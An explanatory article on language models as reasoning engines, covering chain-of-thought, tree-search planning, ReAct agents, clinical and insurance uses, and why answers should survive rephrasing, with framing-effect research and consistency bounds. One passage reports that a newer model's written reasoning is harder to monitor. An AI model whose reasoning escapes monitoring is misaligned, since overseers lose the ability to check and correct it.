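# Language models as reasoning engines, and why their answers should survive rephrasing

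## What does it mean to use a language model as a reasoning engine?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues the text it is given. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents, write code and carry on a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. At first people mostly used them to get facts or prose. Now people and companies also give a model the details of a case and ask for a decision, such as which treatment suits a patient or whether an insurer should pay for it. A model used this way is a reasoning engine, meaning it works from the facts of a case to a conclusion or an action.

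Two doctors may describe the same case differently, one writing that a patient "denies chest pain" and the other writing "no chest pain". A sound recommendation should be the same for both descriptions. Language models do not reliably meet that standard. It is hard to understand how they fail without some idea of how a model gets from a description to a decision. The methods for doing this have changed a good deal since 2022.

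### Predicting the next token

A model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The text that the model starts from is called the prompt. It includes the user's question and usually other text, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the service, worked examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. All of it enters the computation as tokens, so a polite opening phrase can shift the probabilities of what follows, just as a laboratory value can.

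Decoding means picking a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. The alternative is to draw at random, weighted by the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains the name by analogy with physics. A cold system tends to stay in its lowest energy state, and a model at low temperature tends to stay with the most probable token.

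Suppose a model gives "antibiotics" a probability of 0.6, "fluids" 0.3 and "surgery" 0.1. At temperature 1, the software samples each word with those probabilities. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the chance of "antibiotics" to 78% and leaves 20% for "fluids" and 2% for "surgery". As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

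A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Anthropic, which develops Claude, warns in its software documentation that even at a temperature of 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic". Any test of rewording therefore has to allow for how much answers vary when the prompt is unchanged.

### Facts in the model and facts in the prompt

Two early uses of the phrase "reasoning engine" were meant to correct the impression that a language model is a kind of encyclopedia. Both date from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The impression is natural, because a model learns many facts from training on a large part of the internet and will usually complete "The capital of France is" correctly.

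In an interview with ABC News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the right way to think of the models is as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023). He had just warned about hallucinations, in which a model confidently states things that are entirely made up. He said the models can also act as a fact database, but he did not think this was what made them special. He also hoped the model would become a reasoning engine "over time", so the phrase described an aim at least as much as it described GPT-4.

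Two weeks later Dan Shipper, a co-founder of the online publication Every, published an essay there based on the same idea, *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine* (2023). He opens with Percival Lowell, the astronomer who saw straight lines on Mars through a weak telescope and concluded that they were canals built by a struggling civilisation. Lowell could reason well enough, but his facts were bad. Shipper then asked GPT-4 who Dan Shipper was. It correctly said that he was a founder of companies but got the companies wrong. A version of ChatGPT that could search the web answered accurately. The underlying model was the same, but this time the relevant facts were in the prompt and the model only had to work with them.

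Shipper goes further and claims that training mostly improves a model's reasoning rather than its knowledge. That seems too strong. He notes that GPT-4 could earn the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which requires remembering a lot of biology. A model also needs background knowledge to reason about a patient, because the case notes do not explain what the drugs do. It is better to distinguish between two uses of a model than between two parts of it. One use is to retrieve a fact that was in the training text. The other is to combine details from the prompt with background knowledge from training to reach a conclusion that quite possibly nobody has written down before.

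### Writing out the steps

Even with every needed fact in the prompt, a language model that has to answer at once often fails at problems that take several steps. Researchers were already including a few solved examples in prompts, each with a question and its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can solve more of these problems when the examples also include the intermediate reasoning. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first works out that the two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote out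 its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Written reasoning of this sort is called a chain of thought. It plausibly helps because a model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once the model has written the 3, it only has to add 6. Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations on two large Google models, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and PaLM with 540 billion. When the models wrote a row of dots as long as the required equation, they scored about the same as without any reasoning, which suggests that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Reasoning placed after the answer didn't help either, though it should have if the worked examples only helped the models recall relevant knowledge. Writing just the equation was enough for problems of one or two steps, but helped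 little on the harder ones in GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

On GSM8K, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Below about 100 billion parameters it didn't help, because the smaller models of 2022 wrote fluent chains that made no sense. On single-step problems it barely changed scores or slightly lowered them. The researchers read a sample of LaMDA's chains by hand and found that 48 of the 50 that reached a right answer were sound throughout, while 23 of the 50 that reached a wrong one were nearly right, with a minor fault such as a calculation error or one missing step. So a small error can be enough to make the answer wrong, and a change of wording might conceivably cause one.

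Wei and colleagues tested one kind of variation in wording. Three of them independently wrote the reasoning for the same worked examples, and with LaMDA every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin. They concluded that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. However, they compared average scores, and two prompts can both score 50% while getting different questions right.

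Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique, and within a few years developers were training it into the models. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1 as a model that works through a chain-of-thought when it attempts a problem. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, this taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break a tricky step into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was not working.

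The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a comparable training process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which was given no sample reasoning to learn from. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether the code ran, and whether the output had the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1 on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate many solutions, kept the best, mixed them with material unrelated to reasoning (about 800,000 samples in all), and trained on the mixture. A last round of reinforcement learning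 also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of this process rewards a correct answer to a problem as worded. None of the rules compares the model's answers to two wordings of the same problem, so any improvement in consistency across wordings would be a by-product.

By late 2026, this kind of reasoning is no longer optional in the strongest models. It is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Developers can choose among five levels of effort, and Anthropic tells them to omit the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra either, and developers must remove temperature from their requests. Researchers studying stability used to set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. Outside testers can't do that with these models, so they have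 to run each prompt several times instead.

The written chain has also become a less complete record of how a model reaches its answer. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called it a window into the model's behaviour, but said that fully accounting for the computations behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It attributes this partly to greater control over what the model writes on simpler tasks, and partly to the model's ability to solve problems "with fewer written steps". The chain may now reveal less than it did in 2022 about why two wordings of a case led to different decisions.

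### Reasoning as planning

In a simple chain-of-thought, a language model writes one step after another and has no procedure for weighing a step against the alternatives. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats reasoning as a planning problem. Its method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses one language model in two roles. With one prompt, the model proposes actions, meaning possible next steps. With a second prompt, the same model acts as a "world model" and predicts the state an action would lead to. In Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about stacking blocks, a state is an arrangement of the blocks and an action is a move such as picking up the orange one. In a math problem, the state consists of the values worked out so far, and an action is the next subquestion.

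The possible steps and their predicted results form a tree, usually far too large to examine in full. RAP explores it by Monte Carlo tree search, an older planning algorithm that works in repeated rounds. Each round begins at the starting state and moves down through the part of the tree that already exists. At every state s it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

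Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from taking a in s, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of earlier visits to the state that a leads to. The second term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried, and w sets the weight of that term. When the descent reaches a leaf of the tree, the model proposes several new actions and predicts the result of each. The program then simulates further steps until it reaches an end state, choosing the action with the best immediate reward each time. Finally, it uses the rewards along the whole path to update the Q values, so the next round starts with better estimates.

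One possible source of those rewards is the probability that the model assigns to the action. Another is the share of repeated next-state predictions that agree on the most frequent result, with repeatability used as a sign of reliability. A third is the probability of "Yes" when the program asks the model whether the step is correct. The designer can also add a task-specific rule. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues rewarded each goal condition that the blocks satisfied.

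With LLaMA-33B, an openly available model of 33 billion parameters, RAP solved on average 64% of Blocksworld problems that needed two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought solved almost none. RAP with this small model also outperformed GPT-4 with chain-of-thought by a relative 33%. Some of that advantage may come from the program around the language model, which listed the legal moves at every state and checked progress towards the goal. Tree search has since become a small research field. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) counts RAP among the methods that judge a step from the current state and action alone, whereas Retro-Search continues from a step to a final answer before scoring that step.

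RAP plans using only the model's own predictions. If the model mispredicts what a move does, every later step in that branch builds on the error, and nothing in the procedure will reveal it. This is tolerable for block puzzles, but a model planning a cancer treatment may misremember a guideline, so it needs some way to look the guideline up.

### ReAct: alternating thoughts and actions

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had proposed such a way some months before RAP. The name stands for reasoning plus acting. Their starting point is the standard description of an agent. At each time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ. Everything up to that moment makes up the context,

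cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each action in that context. If the agent is to browse an encyclopedia, the set A of available actions might consist of searching for a page, finding a phrase on it and submitting an answer.

ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so writing any text also counts as an action. Yao and colleagues call such a text a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It only extends the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought. When the agent takes an action from A, the environment returns a new observation, which is added to the context. The policy is a language model, and the context is its prompt, which grows with every step.

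Suppose a language model is asked which of two magazines started first. It writes a thought, that it needs both founding dates, and then an action, a search for the first magazine. The software runs the search and adds the opening sentences of the encyclopedia article to the prompt. In its next thought, the model extracts the year, 1844. After a second search, it writes a third thought with the other magazine's year, 1989. The model then compares the two years and submits the first magazine as the answer in a final action. People now usually use the term "AI agent" to mean a language model in a loop like this, with tools whose results are added to its prompt.

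Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B without training it for this, and put a few examples into the prompt. Human annotators had written these examples by solving tasks and recording their thoughts and actions. Two of the tests required factual research. HotpotQA contains questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, and FEVER contains claims to confirm or refute. The search tool was deliberately crude. It returned the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if the article didn't exist.

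In 2022, ReAct beat chain-of-thought without search on FEVER, with 60.9% accuracy against 56.3%, but fell slightly behind it on HotpotQA, with 27.4% exact matches against 29.4%. Actions without thoughts did worse than ReAct on both, scoring 58.9% on FEVER and 25.7% on HotpotQA. Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought gave better scores than either method alone. Sampling several chains-of-thought, and switching to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes, reached 64.6% on FEVER. Running ReAct first, with a vote among chains-of-thought as the fallback, reached 35.1% on HotpotQA. Systems trained specially for the two tasks still did far better, with 89.5% on FEVER and 67.5% on HotpotQA.

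The researchers examined a sample of 200 answers by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method, to find out why ReAct did not perform best on HotpotQA.

| What they found on HotpotQA | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | | |
| Reasoning and facts correct | 94% | 86% |
| Reasoning or facts invented | 6% | 14% |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
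| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Reasoning or facts invented | 0% | 56% |
| Answer correct, but no exact match with the official one | 29% | 28% |

With access to Wikipedia, the model no longer failed by inventing facts in this sample, but it failed for other reasons. ReAct runs went wrong when a search returned nothing or when the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding contributed to the repetition. The last row shows that more than a quarter of the "wrong" answers were right but worded differently from the official solution, which matters for anyone counting changed answers.

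ReAct did better in two tests that required action more than knowledge. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household tasks, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, in a simulated home that can have more than 50 locations. The best ReAct run succeeded in 71% of 134 games, compared with 37% for the best run of BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with over a million real products, where the task is to buy an item that matches a description. ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 29.1% for an agent trained on human demonstrations, 28.7% for one also trained with reinforcement learning, and 59.6% for human experts.

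The 71% figure came from the best of six prompts. Yao and colleagues had three worked examples for each type of task and built the prompts by using different pairs in different orders. The six prompts averaged 57%, and the worst scored 48%. The model, games and decoding rule were the same throughout, so the 23-point spread came entirely from the choice and order of the examples. Later critics have also questioned how much of ReAct's success is due to the thoughts. The loop was nevertheless very influential as a design, and agents in 2026 still use its basic pattern of reasoning, tool call and result.

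### A loop that consults treatment guidelines

A radiation oncology group at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, built a small clinical reasoning engine, described in *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Radiation Oncology* (Putz, Haderlein and colleagues, March 2024). Radiation oncology is a fair test for a reasoning engine because a good recommendation depends on the type and extent of the cancer, earlier treatments, molecular findings and the patient's priorities, all of which the doctor has to reconcile with current guidelines.

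The prototype gives GPT-4 a complex case and one tool, a function that searches five guideline documents for passages by meaning. In each cycle, the model names a document and a search phrase, the tool returns passages, and the model writes down what they imply for the patient and what is still missing. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that it has enough information. The model then submits its recommendation through an action called "Final Answer". A doctor can afterwards read the model's notes and look up the passages, which is an advantage over a recommendation alone.

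Putz and colleagues show one case and call the result sophisticated, but they did not measure how often the system is right, so the example only demonstrates a design. Their paper also includes two errors GPT-4 made without the loop, which suggest what guideline search could and could not fix. In one, GPT-4 cited two clinical trials in support of adding the drug temozolomide to radiation for certain slow-growing brain tumours, but one trial had used a different chemotherapy and the other had enrolled only patients with a more aggressive tumour. A search in the right documents might well have caught that. In the other, GPT-4 summarised a patient as having locally recurrent breast cancer, when she had cancer in the lymph nodes of the opposite side and no local recurrence, as stated in the prompt. Looking up guidelines does not obviously help a system that has misstated the case, and it may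 do harm, since the misstatement will affect what the system searches for. Similarly, if a different description of the patient leads to a different search phrase, the search returns different passages, and every later step builds on them.

### Advice and decisions in 2026

Cancer care is also where researchers have compared models with human decision-makers most systematically. Many hospitals bring difficult cases to a tumor board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a recommendation. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, covering 3,845 patient cases. Models often agreed with the board in common cancers with clear guidelines, with agreement of up to 94% for breast cancer and 93% for prostate cancer. Agreement fell to 72% for cancer of the larynx and to between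 20% and 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a group of rare tumors. In brain cancers, GPT-4 tended to recommend too much treatment whenever a case was unclear. The reviewers consider the models mature enough to assist with documentation and routine cases, but not reliable enough to decide alone.

Twenty-nine of the 31 studies compared the models' recommendations with decisions that real boards had made, mostly in past cases. They measure agreement with experts rather than benefit to patients, and they don't show how many boards consult a model in their ordinary work. The models tested, which range from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are also at least a generation behind current ones. Newer models do somewhat better on health questions. OpenAI reports a score of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on the HealthBench Professional benchmark, compared with 60.5% for the model before it. The review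 also includes an observation relevant to rewording, that how researchers queried a model mattered as much as which model they used. Structured prompts did consistently better than bare questions.

In a tumor board, specialists who know the patient review a model's advice and may discard it. When a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot at home, only the patient reviews the advice. Putz and colleagues regard a high level of medical expertise as critical for judging a model's recommendations, and most patients do not have it. A patient is also unlikely to describe the case in the structured form that produced the high agreement figures.

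In insurance appeals, a decision may take effect without anybody reviewing it. Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and the patient or doctor can appeal a refusal. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose output a person can override from systems whose decisions cannot take effect until a person approves them. This distinction also applies well beyond insurance. The ability to override lets somebody correct an error only if they notice it, whereas required approval means that a person sees the decision before any error in it takes effect.

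Much agent software falls between the two, because the model's behaviour determines when a person reviews a decision. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a model that makes sensible assumptions if the user does not reply, but waits for input on consequential decisions. The company's developer guide also includes ready-made prompt text that makes the model ask less often and finish the task. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect whether a decision reaches a reviewer.

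Seck built a system called Cognitive Core, which assigns each case to one of four levels of review. At the two lower levels, decisions go through with at most a spot check, and at the two higher levels, the process stops until a person acts. He compared it with two common prompting methods, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, on 11 prior authorization appeals. ReAct got 55% of them right, with five errors, and Plan-and-Solve got 45% right, with six. All of these were what Seck calls silent errors, wrong decisions that took effect with no signal that a person should review them. Both methods also tended to overturn the insurer's refusal whether or not the case met the criteria. Cognitive Core had no silent errors because it sent the cases it got wrong to a human reviewer. Seck reports its accuracy as 10 out of 11, although he describes two cases that it decided wrongly. He tested his own system on so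 few cases that each is worth nine percentage points, so the results can illustrate silent errors but can't show how common they are among insurers.

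## Why should a rephrased question get the same answer?

A patient's illness doesn't change when someone describes it in other words, so the right treatment shouldn't change either. Economists and psychologists formalized this principle decades ago. They also found that people often violate it, and they still disagree about whether that is always a mistake.

### The invariance principle

In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) used a term from logic, extensionality. A choice is extensional if it depends only on which options are available, not on how anyone describes them. Arrow called this element of rationality so elementary "that we hardly notice it". For example, if a shopper's income and all prices double on the same day, she can afford exactly what she could before, so she should buy the same goods even though every number in her budget has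 changed.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) called the same idea invariance, the principle that different representations of one choice problem should yield the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them that way. The paper lists invariance among four principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many theorists had rejected the weakest of the four, but Tversky and Kahneman believed that everyone accepted invariance.

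People who violate the principle, choosing differently when the same options are presented differently, can end up with less money. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, although it is $10 better whatever happens. Another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, and all of them chose the better one.

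### Framing effects in people

Psychologists call it a framing effect when equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the programme 400 people would die, and the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They compared it to the way the relative height of two mountains seems to change as the viewer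 moves.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tried this with a medical decision. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Different groups received the same data in different forms. Some saw the chances of living and others the chances of dying, and only some were told which treatment was which. The figures in the two main versions were as follows.

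| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival version** | | |
| Live through treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| **Mortality version** | | |
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead after one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead after five years | 66 | 78 |

Each number in the lower half is 100 minus the one in the upper half. Yet Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival version preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version. Arrow reports a similar difference among physicians, 84% of whom chose surgery in the survival version and 50% in the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% feels like a larger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

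A later replication suggests a more mundane explanation, that many readers misunderstood one of the two equivalent versions. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, gave the problem to 150 students in Milan, a third of them in medicine and a third in statistics. Surgery got 81.3% of the choices in the survival version and only 20.0% in the mortality version, an even larger swing than in 1982. But several students complained about the arithmetic. They had read the running totals as new deaths in each period, so that surgery seemed to kill 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 patients out of 100, and radiation 101. When Macchi and Zulato gave separate numbers instead (10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more), the framing effect disappeared. Similarly, a language model that changes its answer when a question is rephrased may have weighed the facts differently or may have misread one of the texts.

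It is also unclear how much framing matters outside the laboratory. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They found no significant link between the framing of outcomes and the treatment chosen, but the physicians tended to present outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation in wording that could have had an effect.

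### What a conflict between answers proves

The most basic reason to care about stability is that conflicting answers to the same question reveal a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such conflicts to test models whose decisions are too good, or too hard to verify, for people to grade. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the criminal record.

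The number of conflicts also puts a limit on accuracy. Suppose each question has exactly one right answer and a model answers it in two wordings. Let e₁ be 1 if the first answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define e₂ likewise for the second. If the two answers conflict, at most one can be right, so e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1. If they agree, the sum may be 0. When a share d of all pairs conflict, it follows that

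average error = average of (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ d/2.

If a model's answers to two wordings of a question conflict 20% of the time, its average accuracy over both wordings is at most 90% and may be far lower. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an insurer should pay for a treatment, exactly one of two conflicting answers is wrong, so on those pairs the model is right half the time, no better than guessing at random.

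If a model's answers to k wordings of a question are not all the same, at least one is wrong. If D is the share of questions with such a conflict, the average error rate is at least D/k. For five wordings and conflicts on 40% of questions, that gives 8%. This bound is often loose because it counts only one error per conflict, even when the answers split three to two and at least two must be wrong. A tighter bound counts at least k − m wrong answers for each question, where m is the number of times the most common answer occurs.

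The bound holds whatever caused the conflict, including ordinary variation between runs. Conflicting answers to two wordings therefore prove that at least one is wrong, but not that the change in wording caused the conflict. To show that, researchers need a retest baseline, the share of answers that change when they run the identical prompt again.

A model that is right in every wording is consistent, but a consistent model may be wrong every time. For example, a program that recommended surgery for every patient would never contradict itself, even when surgery was the wrong choice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 49.2% of the questions, so it was wrong in every paraphrase for the other 50.8%. Some of those wrong answers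 probably differed between paraphrases, and a consistency check would have caught them. But where the model repeated the same wrong answer, only someone who knew the right one could have noticed.

### Fairness, testing and evidence

A second reason is fairness to the people whose cases a model decides. If two patients have the same illness and medical history, and a model recommends different treatments because they write differently, neither patient could get a good explanation for the difference. This objection applies even when there is no single right answer. A hospital that is short of a drug may fairly draw lots for it, because everyone has the same chance. But the way people write depends on their schooling, first language and age, so a model that responds to wording could favour the same groups again and again. It could also favour anyone who had learned which phrases work, which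 is a serious worry in insurance appeals. Doctors also disagree about the same case, so it is fairer to compare models with them than with perfect consistency. Consistency alone doesn't make a model fair either, since it can treat everyone equally badly.

Stability also determines how useful a test result is. A developer who tests a model on one wording of each question usually wants to know how it will do when users ask in their own words. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and an average of 37.4% on the paraphrases, so the original test was a good guide to the overall score. It was a much worse guide to particular questions, because the model got only 25.0% of them right in every paraphrase, and for about 24% its success depended on which paraphrase it received. A hospital might therefore learn how often a model is right from one wording, provided the wording is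 typical, but a patient can't learn that way whether the model is right about one case. Even the average may shift if the wordings differ in kind, as in the studies of tumor boards, where structured prompts consistently did better than bare questions.

The remaining reason matters most to people who question a model to find out what it knows or values. If a model favours the certain programme in the disease problem when the text mentions lives saved, but rejects it when the text mentions deaths, a researcher who used only one version would report a firm attitude to risk that the model doesn't have. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes consistency across contexts as a measure of a model's credibility, and *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses consistency across neighbouring questions to diagnose truthfulness. The idea is sensible, but it has the weakness noted earlier, that a model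 may well repeat a misconception in every wording if it is common in the training text. An unstable answer is modestly informative too, because it suggests that the model has no settled view.

### When the wording carries information

Some psychologists reject the strict principle of invariance. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that people don't choose their words at random. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent, because people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full.

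Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof that this can matter to a rational listener. Let C be some fact that is relevant to the decision, and let "A" and "B" be the two possible descriptions. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

For example, suppose half of all new treatments are better than the standard one, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others. For the rest, they quote the mortality rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better than the standard at 67% (0.4 out of 0.6), and a patient who hears a mortality rate should put it at 25% (0.1 out of 0.4). The two rates may be logically equivalent, but the doctor's choice of which to quote is evidence about the treatment.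 Sher and McKenzie therefore require the same decision only for descriptions that are information equivalent.

Real speakers do behave somewhat like this. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants reported on a research team's record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the team's successes rather than its failures if they had read that the team was impressive. Many listeners also defend their sensitivity to wording. In another experiment, just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether the doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". This counts against Kahneman's earlier claim that people susceptible to framing wish they could avoid it.

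This argument is convincing for descriptions of a single option, but less so for comparisons. In the lung cancer study, both treatments were described in the same frame, so it is hard to see why the word "die" should favour radiation. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established a leakage explanation for the disease problem, which has the same structure. Leakage also matters less when the prompt is complete. If the text already states how well the standard treatment works, readers can learn little more about it from the doctor's choice between survival and mortality.

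A patient's wording can also be informative. Someone who writes "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing" may tend to play down symptoms, and a good doctor might ask a few more questions. A model that did the same would not be making a mistake. In a typical test, though, the researchers choose the paraphrases, so the wording isn't evidence about any patient, and the model usually has no way to know that. Some of the changes these tests count as failures could therefore come from a habit that is reasonable in ordinary use. This is a plausible defence of a small shift in urgency, but a poor one of a change from surgery to radiation when "hypertension" replaces "high blood pressure".

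### When several answers are acceptable

The error bound assumes one right answer, and many decisions don't have one. McKenzie and colleagues criticize invariance for its hidden assumption that a rational person can always rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. In a medical version of their example, a patient scores treatments on length of life and on comfort, and considers a point of length worth somewhere between two and three points of comfort. Treatment A, which scores 5 for length and 5 for comfort, is then better than treatment B, which scores 4 and 6. But the patient's values don't settle whether A is better than treatment C, which scores 4 and 7.5. C is better if a point of length is worth two points of comfort, and A is better if it is worth three. If a model recommends A in one wording and C in another, neither recommendation is necessarily wrong.

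In such cases, we can't conclude anything from d/2 until someone has judged that the two answers can't both be acceptable. A careful test would have clinicians make that judgment before counting the conflicts as errors. The argument from fairness still applies, however, and a model could give the same answer to both wordings by saying that both treatments are reasonable and that the choice depends on how much the patient values comfort.

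Some questions are too ambiguous to answer as asked. If someone asks "Can I take these together?" without naming the drugs, the best reply is to ask which drugs they mean. A model that guesses may guess differently when the wording changes, and it should ask rather than guess more consistently. A test that accepts only final answers will penalise a model for asking, even if it asks for every wording of the question.

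### Which changes should change the decision

A fair test of stability changes the wording of a question but not the facts in it. The instructions for generating paraphrases in *Illusions of Confidence?* set a good minimum standard. The new question must have the same truth conditions as the original and must not add facts or questions. For a medical case, this standard divides changes roughly as follows.

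| Change | Example | Should it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | Yes, if the symptom is relevant |
| Severity | "a mild headache" becomes "the worst headache of my life" | Yes, it may point to an emergency |
| Timing | weakness that began an hour ago, or last month | Yes, some treatments work only early |
| Synonym | "high blood pressure" becomes "hypertension" | No |
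| Tone or spelling | an added "please", or a typing error | No, if the meaning stays clear |
| Order of facts | allergies listed before or after medications | No, unless the order shows what happened first |
| Survival or mortality | "90 of 100 survive" becomes "10 of 100 die" | No, if the prompt gives the full figures for each option |

The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether the decision should change, because deleting "no" from a long case description can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A model that ignored the case could get a perfect score on a test that used only harmless paraphrases, so the test also needs some changes of the first three kinds.

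The meaning of some words also depends on who is writing. In everyday English, "he denies it" suggests that the speaker doubts him, but in a doctor's notes, "denies chest pain" is the conventional way to record that the patient reports none. The right response to "denies" therefore depends on whether it appears in medical notes or in everyday English.

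## How is stability under rephrasing measured?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's advice depends on how its doctors word their notes. It writes each of a set of cases in several ways, checks that the versions mean the same thing, runs the model on all of them, reduces each output to an answer, and counts the cases in which the answers differ. If the answers differ in 12% of cases, the wording didn't necessarily matter in all of them. Some rewrites may describe a slightly different patient, the model may give different answers even to identical wording, and the scoring may treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different diagnoses.

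### Testing without an answer key

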